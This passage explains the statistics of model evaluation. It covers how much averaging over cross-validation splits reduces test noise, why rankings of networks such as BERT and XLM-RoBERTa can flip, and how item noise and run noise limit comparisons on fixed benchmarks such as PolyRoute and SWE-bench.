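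## Twenty splits on medical images and reviews

The interval from single losses needs only one pass of cross-validation, and its formula doesn't take further splits into account. Averaging over more splits can still make a mean steadier, and Eve and colleagues, who were concerned with small datasets, measured by how much. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, had estimated that 100 samples in a brain-imaging study leave an error bar of about ±10%, and that the standard error across folds strongly understates it.

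### The sample gain

A researcher can make a score less noisy by testing on more examples or by averaging over more splits. The sample gain is how many times larger the test set would have to be for a single split to have as little test noise as the average over k splits. With 1,000 emails and an 80/20 split, a gain of 5 means that averaging over k splits gives as little test noise as training one network on 800 emails and testing it on 1,000 new ones.

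The test noise of a trained predictor is the gap δ between its empirical risk on the test part and its expected risk. For k splits it is the average of the k gaps. If V_k(m) is the variance of this average when each test part has m examples, the sample gain is N/n₂, where N is the smallest test size for which

V₁(N) ≤ V_k(n₂).

To measure δ, one has to know the expected risk almost exactly. Eve and colleagues therefore took large datasets and divided each into three parts:

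- The study set plays the role of a researcher's small dataset. They split it at random up to 200 times, with 20% for testing.
- The outer set supplies extra test examples for the predictor from the first split, to find out how V₁ falls as the test set grows.
- The benchmarking set, with 100,000 to 600,000 examples, gives the expected risk of every predictor.

They repeated the whole procedure with fresh study sets, 1,000 times on simulated data and usually 50 times on real data, and computed the variances across these repetitions. Researchers who only want to average over more splits don't need the two large sets.

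### Gains on simulated and real data

The simulated task is a linear regression with five variables and no noise in the outcome. One of the four algorithms, random features, computes 50 random nonlinear functions of the variables and fits a ridge regression to them. It draws new functions for every fit, as the neural network does with its starting weights.

The images come from PatchCamelyon, a dataset from *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018). Each one is a small patch of a microscope scan of a lymph node, and the network predicts whether its centre contains metastatic cancer. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The transformer learned little with these settings, reaching between 51% and 59% accuracy when guessing gives 50%.

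The third task is to predict the star rating of a Yelp review, from one to five, with one of three pretrained language models. Gains refer to squared error on the simulated data and to accuracy on the real data.

| Data and training size | Algorithm | 5 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 1,000 | Ridge regression | 2.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| | Extremely randomized trees | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
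| | Small neural network | 3.3 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| | Random features | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| PatchCamelyon, 400 | DenseNet121 | 4.7 | 7.8 | |
| | MobileNetV2 | 4.6 | 7.6 | |
| | WideResNet101_2 | 5.3 | 11.1 | |
| | ViT-B/16 | 5.9 | 8.6 | |
| Yelp, 1,000 | BERT | 3.7 | 7.4 | |
| | XLM-RoBERTa | 3.6 | 11.1 | |
| | Qwen3-0.6B | 2.9 | 6.1 | |

The gains on real data are rough estimates. The two values of 11.1 each have a 95% interval from 7.9 to 16.7. Eve and colleagues checked such intervals on groups of 50 simulated repetitions. The intervals covered the reference value only 90% of the time, and the estimates tended to be 3% to 14% too high. The two gains above 5 after five splits are probably noise, because k splits can't be more informative than k independent tests unless their errors are negatively correlated.

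Eve and colleagues conclude that stopping after five splits is often too early. For ridge regression, this is partly because random splits leave some examples untested. O'Connell and Speiser prove that K-fold has the lowest variance of any scheme, to a first approximation. The algorithms whose gain goes well beyond 5 are better evidence for using many splits.

Stratifying the splits by class made little difference for the three convolutional networks, but it halved the variance of the transformer's single-split accuracy. The transformer often gave nearly the same prediction for every image, so its score depended on how many of the test images happened to contain cancer. Stratification takes no extra effort, and Eve and colleagues recommend it for all classification tasks.

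### Redundancy

A gain of 15 is possible, even though a dataset of 1,000 emails is only five times as large as a test part of 200, because repeated splits average over predictors as well as over emails. Suppose that each of A's networks misclassifies 15% of all emails. If they all misclassify the same 150 emails, further splits can at most bring the whole dataset into the test, and the gain stops at 5. If each network misclassifies a different 15%, the average loss on any email over many networks is close to 0.15, so the result hardly depends on which emails are in the dataset.

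Redundancy, written ω, measures where an algorithm lies between these extremes. After a few splits, the researcher takes the examples that two splits have both tested and computes the correlation between the two predictors' losses on them. The redundancy is this correlation, averaged over the pairs of splits, times the test fraction n₂/n. For example, two of A's networks might share 40 test emails and misclassify six each, three of them the same. The correlation is then

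(3/40 − 0.15²) / (0.15 × 0.85) = 0.41,

and the redundancy is 0.2 × 0.41, or 0.08.

Two test parts have a fraction n₂/n of their examples in common. If only these shared examples make the test noise of two splits correlated, the correlation is ω. By the formula for the mean of correlated scores, averaging k splits then multiplies the variance by ω + (1 − ω)/k. The sample gain is the reciprocal, provided that test noise variance is inversely proportional to test size:

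gain ≈ k / (1 + (k − 1)ω).

| Splits (k) | Gain at ω = 0.2 | Gain at ω = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 10.3 |
| 200 | 4.9 | 18.3 |
| No limit | 5 | 20 |

With an 80/20 split, ω is at most 0.2, which is also Nadeau and Bengio's guess for the correlation between splits. Ridge regression comes very close to 0.2, with measured gains of 2.7, 4.1 and 4.8. Going from 20 splits to 200 takes ten times the computation and lowers the standard deviation of the test noise by 8% at ω = 0.2 and by 25% at ω = 0.05.

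The approximation leaves out one source of correlation. An email in the test part of one split is in the training part of most other splits, so it also influences their predictors. A researcher can't estimate this effect from the study set alone. In the simulations, it was small with 25 or more training examples. With 5 to 10, it added about 0.15 to 0.22 to the correlation, and the gain after 20 splits was only 2.2 to 4.0.

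Eve and colleagues compared the gains predicted by the formula with those measured on PatchCamelyon for 36 combinations of network, training size and performance measure. The gain predicted from the redundancy after five splits was between 0.38 and 1.29 times the measured gain, with a median of 1.04.

The paper proposes computing the redundancy after three to five splits and stopping if it is high. It tests this rule on 243 simulated configurations, using a preregistered design, and sorts 12,150 runs into thirds by their redundancy after three splits. No run in the highest third came from a configuration with a gain of 10 or more after 20 splits. For a gain of at least 7, a threshold chosen afterwards, 2% of the runs in the highest third came from such configurations, compared with 34% in the lowest third.

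High redundancy is therefore a good reason to stop adding splits, but more splits may not be worthwhile even when redundancy is low. Most of the large gains came from decision trees, so the evidence is narrower than it looks from the number of runs. The rule also requires a loss for each example, so it doesn't work for AUROC, which compares pairs of examples.

### Retraining on a fixed split

Retraining on one split with new seeds averages out only the mistakes that vary between fits. It can't correct for an unusually hard test set, because every fit is tested on the same one.

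If a share f of the test noise variance changes between fits on the same split, k fits have a gain of

k / (1 + (k − 1)(1 − f)),

which never exceeds 1/(1 − f). Eve and colleagues measured f, and the gain from 20 fits, on simulated data with 100 training examples.

| Algorithm | f | Gain, one split | Gain, 20 new splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| Extremely randomized trees | 1% | 1.0 | 3.8 |
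| Small neural network | 55% | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Random features | 65% | 2.3 | 9.3 |

Retraining the trees algorithm on the same split adds almost nothing because, although the algorithm is random, each fit already averages 200 trees. For random features, two thirds of the noise changes between fits, but even unlimited retraining on one split could not raise the gain above 2.9.

### Variation in the quality of the trained models

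The sample gain does not include differences in quality among the trained predictors. Each δ compares a predictor's test score with the same predictor's expected risk, so the effect of an unusually good training set cancels. The gain therefore applies to the average expected risk of the k trained predictors, which is also the quantity that the interval from single losses estimates.

For the population target, differences in quality between datasets also matter, and more splits don't remove them. Eve and colleagues write that these differences dominate the covariance between the original scores of different splits. Subtracting each predictor's expected risk typically made that covariance 10 to 1,000 times smaller. In the simulations, part of the reduction must come from the design, because every repetition drew new regression coefficients, which could make the problem harder or easier.

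Suppose that test noise and variation in quality are uncorrelated and contribute equally to the variance of a single score, and that the qualities of two predictors trained on the same dataset have a correlation of 0.8. With ω = 0.2, averaging over 20 splits reduces the test noise variance to 24% of its original value, but the variance in quality only to 81%. The total variance therefore falls by a factor of 1.9, less than the sample gain of 4.2.

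### BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and failed trainings

Eve and colleagues also asked how often cross-validation ranks two algorithms correctly. They based the true ranking on each algorithm's average benchmarking accuracy over the 1,000 models it had produced at each training size. With 3,000 Yelp reviews for training, BERT was ahead of XLM-RoBERTa by 0.56 percentage points, a small but significant difference (p = 0.037).

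With a single split, BERT came out ahead in only 24% of the 50 runs. That rose to 30% with five splits and 56% with 20. Testing on more reviews without adding splits lowered the share to at most 18%.

This happens because XLM-RoBERTa usually wins but occasionally fails to learn, and its accuracy then drops far enough to lower its average. Suppose, as an invented example with similar numbers, that XLM-RoBERTa is 1 point better on 95% of splits and 30 points worse on the other 5%. BERT is then 0.55 points better on average but wins only one split in twenty. Over 20 splits, BERT has the higher average whenever XLM-RoBERTa fails at least once, which happens in 64% of 20-split comparisons. With five splits, it happens in 23%. A larger test set doesn't help because it only makes the comparison between one pair of trained models more precise, and in most pairs XLM-RoBERTa really is better.

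Using 20 splits instead of one raised the share of runs that ranked the models correctly from 24% to 56% (p = 0.0025). That is still close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the 95% interval for 28 successes in 50 runs is 42% to 69%. With 20 splits, the experiment no longer favoured the wrong model, but it did not reliably identify the right one. With 1,000 training reviews, where BERT's lead was 2.9 points, one split gave the right order in 68% of runs and 20 splits did in 78%, which is not a significant improvement.

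The right ranking is also debatable. Dietterich's mail program retrains for each customer without supervision, so a failed run leaves that customer with a useless junk filter, and the mean is the appropriate measure. A researcher who trains one model and checks it before use can restart a failed run, and would probably prefer XLM-RoBERTa.

Such failures are a known problem in fine-tuning. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) reports that identical training with different seeds sometimes produces useless models, and that correcting the optimizer, the initial weights of the top layers and the length of training eliminated the failures. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) reports many more failed runs on samples of 1,000 examples than on full datasets, and attributes them to the smaller number of training steps. Eve and colleagues trained on 2,250 reviews (the other 750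 were for validation) in three passes with batches of 32, or about 210 steps. If XLM-RoBERTa failed for the same reason, longer training might reverse the ranking.

### The right order without a significant difference

On PatchCamelyon, Eve and colleagues compared the three convolutional networks in pairs at five training sizes. They also applied the corrected resampled t-test, which has a variance factor of 1/k + n₂/n₁, within each of the 50 runs. In the table, D is DenseNet121, M is MobileNetV2 and W is WideResNet101_2. The last four columns give the share of runs in which the true leader was significantly better by this test.

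| Leader, rival | Training images | True lead, points | Right order, 1 split | Right order, 20 splits | Power, k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, M | 24 | 2.6 | 38% | 56% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| D, M | 80 | 0.8 | 56% | 60% | 6% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| M, D | 240 | 0.9 | 46% | 82% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| M, D | 400 | 0.3 | 46% | 70% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| M, D | 640 | 0.1* | 46% | 54% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
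| D, W | 24 | 4.4 | 44% | 74% | 8% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| D, W | 80 | 6.7 | 70% | 100% | 0% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| D, W | 240 | 2.5 | 62% | 96% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| D, W | 400 | 3.6 | 72% | 100% | 2% | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| D, W | 640 | 4.0 | 76% | 100% | 0% | 16% | 24% | 32% |
| M, W | 24 | 1.8 | 50% | 56% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| M, W | 80 | 5.9 | 64% | 96% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| M, W | 240 | 3.4 | 72% | 100% | 0% | 4% | 6% | 0% |
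| M, W | 400 | 3.9 | 78% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| M, W | 640 | 4.0 | 74% | 100% | 4% | 28% | 24% | 26% |

*Not significant even across all 50 runs, so the last four columns count rejections in either direction.

In six of the fifteen comparisons, using 20 splits ranked the two algorithms correctly in every run, but the test detected the difference in at most 32% of those runs. Where power rose at all, it stopped rising after about five to ten splits. Later changes in power are within the noise expected from 50 runs.

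The comparison ranks two networks correctly if the better one's mean lead is above zero, but the difference is significant only if that lead exceeds a threshold that further splits barely lower. Suppose one network is 4 points better, and its lead has a standard deviation of 5 points across splits, while its mean lead over 20 splits has a standard deviation of 2 points across datasets. One split then gives the right order about 79% of the time, and 20 splits do so about 98% of the time. But the corrected test requires a mean lead of 5.7 points, which occurs in only about 20% of datasets. Even unlimited splits would lower the threshold only to 4.9 points, still above the true lead. These figures are invented but close to the last row of the table.

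The threshold is probably higher than necessary for these networks. It is based on an assumed correlation of 0.2 between splits, but the standard deviations in the example imply about 0.12. For accuracy on PatchCamelyon, the measured redundancy was between 0.03 and 0.10. Redundancy describes one network at a time and ignores variation in quality, so it can't directly replace the 0.2 in the test.

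Eve and colleagues describe the test as calibrated but conservative, because it rejected in less than 3% of runs on average when they compared each network with itself. That check was too easy, because both groups of scores came from splits of the same images and any peculiarity of the dataset affected them equally. An uncorrected t-test should pass it too. The check therefore provides no evidence about the false positive rate when two different networks are equally good, because a dataset can then favour one of them.

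For researchers who need only the order of the algorithms, more splits can greatly reduce the amount of data required. Eve and colleagues compared versions of the trees algorithm with 2, 20 and 200 trees, and looked for the smallest dataset that ranked all three correctly in 95% of runs. With one split, the dataset had to be 10.7 times as large as with ten splits and 92 times as large as with a hundred. This is a favourable case because the versions differ mainly in how much random variation they average out, so most of the noise in the comparison is probably new on every split. More splits may help much less when the algorithms are unrelated.

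A significant result on PatchCamelyon would require more images. In the example with a 4-point lead, 20 splits would reach 80% power with about 2,750 images instead of 800, assuming both standard deviations are inversely proportional to the square root of the dataset size.

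## PolyRoute and the limits of one fixed test set

Researchers often can't draw new splits because the benchmark has a fixed test set or the models are already trained, as commercial language models are. They then have only one split (k = 1) and one score for each system, so they have to estimate the noise from the individual right and wrong answers behind each score.

*PolyRoute* (Khan and Kumar K S, November 2026) is a benchmark of this kind, with 322 customer-support messages in 12 languages that a system must send to billing, technical support or "other". Five of the six best systems on its first leaderboard are versions of one multilingual model that differ only in their fine-tuning data. They score between 93.8% and 96.6%.

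### The smallest detectable difference on 322 messages

If two systems disagree on a share d of the messages and one leads by δ, the difference in their losses on a message has variance d − δ², as in the interval from single losses. When the systems score almost the same, δ² is negligible, so the standard error of the lead over n messages is about √(d/n), as in McNemar's test.

Khan and Kumar K S use a two-sided test at the 1% level and want 80% power. The multipliers are 2.576 and 0.842, which add up to 3.42, so

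minimum detectable difference ≈ 3.42 × √(d/n).

On average, a pair of the five fine-tuned systems disagrees on 3.6% of the messages, or about 12. The standard error of the difference between two systems is √(0.036/322), or 1.06 percentage points, and the minimum detectable difference is 3.6 points. The largest gap among the five is 2.8 points, or nine messages. Khan and Kumar K S conclude that the five can't be ranked on this test set, and advise against ranking any systems within about 4 points of each other.

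The advice is sensible, but 2.8 points is an observed gap, so it should be compared with the critical difference, which is only 2.576 × 1.06, or 2.7 points. The best of the five would then be significantly better than the worst, but the normal approximation is too crude for a dozen disagreements. In the exact test, a gap of nine messages is significant at the 1% level only if the two systems disagree on exactly nine messages and the same system is right every time (p = 0.004). If the disagreements split ten to one, p rises to 0.012.

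The formula also fails when few disagreements are expected. Two systems that disagree on 3.6% of the messages can differ by at most 3.6 points, and only if every disagreement favours the same system. With fewer than about 12 expected disagreements (3.42² is 11.7), the formula gives a difference larger than the disagreement rate d, which is impossible. For the 26 or so messages in a single language and a disagreement rate of 25%, it gives 33.5 points, so no true lead between two such systems is detectable with 80% power.

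A larger test set would help. At the same disagreement rate, detecting a true lead of 2 points takes about 1,050 messages, and detecting 1 point takes about 4,200. At the more usual 5% significance level, the required sizes are about 710 and 2,800.

### What repeated runs on the same items reduce

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this kind of analysis to evaluations of language models. Miller treats the questions as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The score then has two kinds of noise. Item noise comes from having these questions and not others. Run noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time. With K answers from each model to each of n questions, the minimum detectable difference is

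(z_α/2 + z_β) × √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n),

where ω² is the variance of the true lead from question to question, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of each model's answers to a fixed question. More runs shrink only the last two terms. For a claim about these n questions alone, ω² drops out and enough runs can make the standard error as small as we like. For a claim about new questions, ω²/n is a floor, like the sampling variance in repeated splits.

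In Miller's example, two models answer 198 questions, with the probability of a correct answer spread evenly from 0 to 1. Miller reports that increasing the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points, at the 5% level with 80% power. These figures mistakenly use ω² = 1/9. The stated correlation of 0.5 between the models gives ω² = 1/12, so the correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points. Even with unlimited answers per question, the minimum detectable difference would be 5.7 points.

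The same calculation works for PolyRoute if training seeds take the place of repeated answers. Khan and Kumar K S trained their best system with three seeds and got scores of 96.6%, 96.9% and 95.7%. Any two of the resulting models disagreed on 2.7% of the messages, so most of the 3.6% disagreement between systems could come from retraining alone. If all five systems vary this much, run noise accounts for 0.027 of the variance of 0.036 and item noise for the other 0.009. Averaging each system's results over five seeds would then lower the minimum detectable difference from 3.6 to 2.3 points, and unlimited seeds would lower it to 1.8. These estimates are rough because only one system has more than one seed.

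Miller advises against removing run noise by setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick its most probable next word. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero it always gives its more probable answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1. This removes the run noise but triples the item variance from 1/12 to 1/4, and rerunning the model cannot lower item variance.

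More runs or a lower temperature will not help if the questions are related. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times as large after allowing for the shared passages. PolyRoute's messages fall into 36 groups of at most ten, one for each combination of language and department, and six of the best fine-tuned system's 11 mistakes are in Bengali or Tamil. The standard error √(d/n) may therefore be too small for new messages.

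### Measurements of item noise and run noise

How much rerunning helps depends on the relative size of the two kinds of noise, and several groups have measured this since 2025. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 language models 99 programming problems, five times each. For 80% of the problems, on average, a model either succeeded on all five runs or failed on all five, so there was little run-to-run noise to average out. Even unlimited reruns would narrow the confidence interval for a model's score on new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Five runs per problem were also too few to separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard, even with paired comparisons.

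Their data also show how much the width of a confidence interval depends on whether it is for the score on these problems or on new ones. GPT-4.1 solved 59.6% of the 99 problems. The 95% interval for its score is 4.1 points wide for these problems and 18.2 points wide for new ones. Treating the 495 answers as independent gives a width of 8.6 points, which is too wide for these problems and too narrow for new ones.

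Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that run noise usually exceeds item noise. The difference is that Wang compared models in pairs. Most models find the same questions hard, so much of the item noise cancels in the subtraction. Run noise does not cancel, because two models' random choices are independent. The accompanying data page, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives standard errors for two benchmarks of real software problems, with one answer per problem. In percentage points:

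| | SWE-bench Verified (500 problems) | SWE-bench Pro (731 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One model's score, all noise | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| One model's score, item noise only | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Difference between two models, all noise | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Difference between two models, item noise only | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On SWE-bench Verified, item noise makes up about two thirds of the variance of one model's score but only 1% of the variance of the difference between two models' scores. Reruns therefore make the difference much more precise but improve the precision of a single score only slightly. The gain is smaller on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming exercises, where pairing and averaging together lower the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, item noise dominated the paired comparisons at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise dominated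 at 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which may be one reason reruns helped so little.

Studies that only repeat runs leave out item noise. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran software agents (language models that use tools) ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove this variation. Using the median of 1.5 points, they calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These run counts apply only to the same 500 problems. For new problems, an item noise of 0.22 points, as in Wang's data, would put the minimum detectable difference at 0.6 points even with unlimited runs. The minimum would be higher for agents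 that succeed on different kinds of problems.

Run noise can also be much larger. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) is a benchmark of 200 questions that models answer with a chemistry simulator. Over four runs, one model switched between right and wrong on 59% of the questions. The standard deviation between reruns was 4.1 points. If questions switched independently, the true standard deviation could be at most 3.5 points, so either something affected whole runs or the estimate, which comes from very few runs, is too high by chance.

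*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance in its results to repeats, but that term appears to capture only shifts that affect a whole run. Random changes in single answers are probably part of the quarter of the variance that the analysis leaves unexplained, so the 1% figure does not necessarily contradict the points above.

### Part-of-speech taggers on random splits

Researchers who can retrain the systems can check whether a ranking on the fixed test set holds on other splits. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, did this for six taggers, programs that label each word with its part of speech. Most researchers had compared taggers on the same sections of the *Wall Street Journal* from the Penn Treebank. Gorman and Bedrick retrained all six on that standard split and found every difference significant. They then drew 20 random splits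 of the same sentences and repeated the tests with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of splits. They did the same with OntoNotes, a relabelled version of much of the text.

| Taggers compared (better one second) | Lead on the standard split, points | Random splits with a significant lead, Penn Treebank | Same, OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 0.68 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 0.08 | 20 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
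| LAPOS, Stanford | 0.13 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Stanford, NLP4J | 0.07 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 0.32 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS was almost never significant, and on OntoNotes Stanford was behind in 14 of the 20 splits. The stricter threshold probably isn't the only reason, because two smaller leads were significant under it on nearly every split of the Penn Treebank. Gorman and Bedrick suspect that years of competition on one test set have favoured systems that happen to suit it, and they recommend adding random splits to the evaluation.

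Another possible explanation is that random splits made a real strength of the Stanford tagger harder to detect. All the taggers scored slightly higher on random splits, probably because sentences from one article landed in both the training and the test part. The word "asbestos", for example, occurs 15 times in one training article of the standard split but only once in its test part. Stanford's advantage on the standard split was largest for words missing from the training data, which are rarer in random splits. It tagged 90.6% of these words correctly on the standard split, compared with 88.7% for LAPOS.

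### New text and the population target

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits overestimate performance on new data. They compared several kinds of split with newly sampled text on seven language tasks, measuring the share of a simple baseline's errors that a system removes. Random splits overestimated performance on all seven. For a part-of-speech tagger, the share was 0.961 on the standard split, 0.962 on random splits and 0.927 on articles from the news agency Xinhua. In a task that involved detecting two swapped words, the share fell from 0.81 on random splits to 0.45 on new books.

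The ranking could also change. Søgaard and colleagues removed the tagger's final layer, which chooses the labels of a sentence jointly. This lowered the result on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on the Xinhua articles from 0.927 to 0.930, a significant improvement. Adding more random splits would only make a researcher more certain that the joint layer helps.

Xinhua is a different source from the *Wall Street Journal*, so one can object that the population has changed. Søgaard and colleagues answer that users expect a tagger trained on one newspaper to work on another. They also found that a simple classifier could distinguish the new articles from one part of the Penn Treebank with 69% accuracy, not much above the 64% it achieved when distinguishing two parts of the Treebank from each other.

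They recommend several independent test sets or, if those are unavailable, deliberately difficult splits that make the test part as unlike the training part as possible. Even the difficult splits gave estimates that were too optimistic on four of the seven tasks. *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) describes a speech recognition study that found random splits preferable to difficult ones, and attributes the lack of consensus to experiments with too few languages, datasets and models.

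Random splits test whether a ranking depends on which sentences of the collection landed in the test part. The population target requires fresh data from the same source. For newspaper text, that means new articles, so even a random split has to keep all sentences from an article in the same part. Whether "the same source" means one newspaper or all news depends on the intended use. No standard error for the population target, including the Nadeau-Bengio correction, accounts for a change of source, and adding more splits or more sentences from the old source will not reveal its effect.

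PolyRoute has a second test set of 156 messages that either mix languages or are in Hindi or Arabic written in Latin letters. On the main test set, a fine-tuned English model scored 73.6% and the original multilingual model 77.3%. On the second set, the English model scored 96.2% and the multilingual one 79.5%. A language model wrote the messages in both sets, so neither shows how the systems would handle messages from real customers. Khan and Kumar K S plan to replace at least the test messages with ones written by people.
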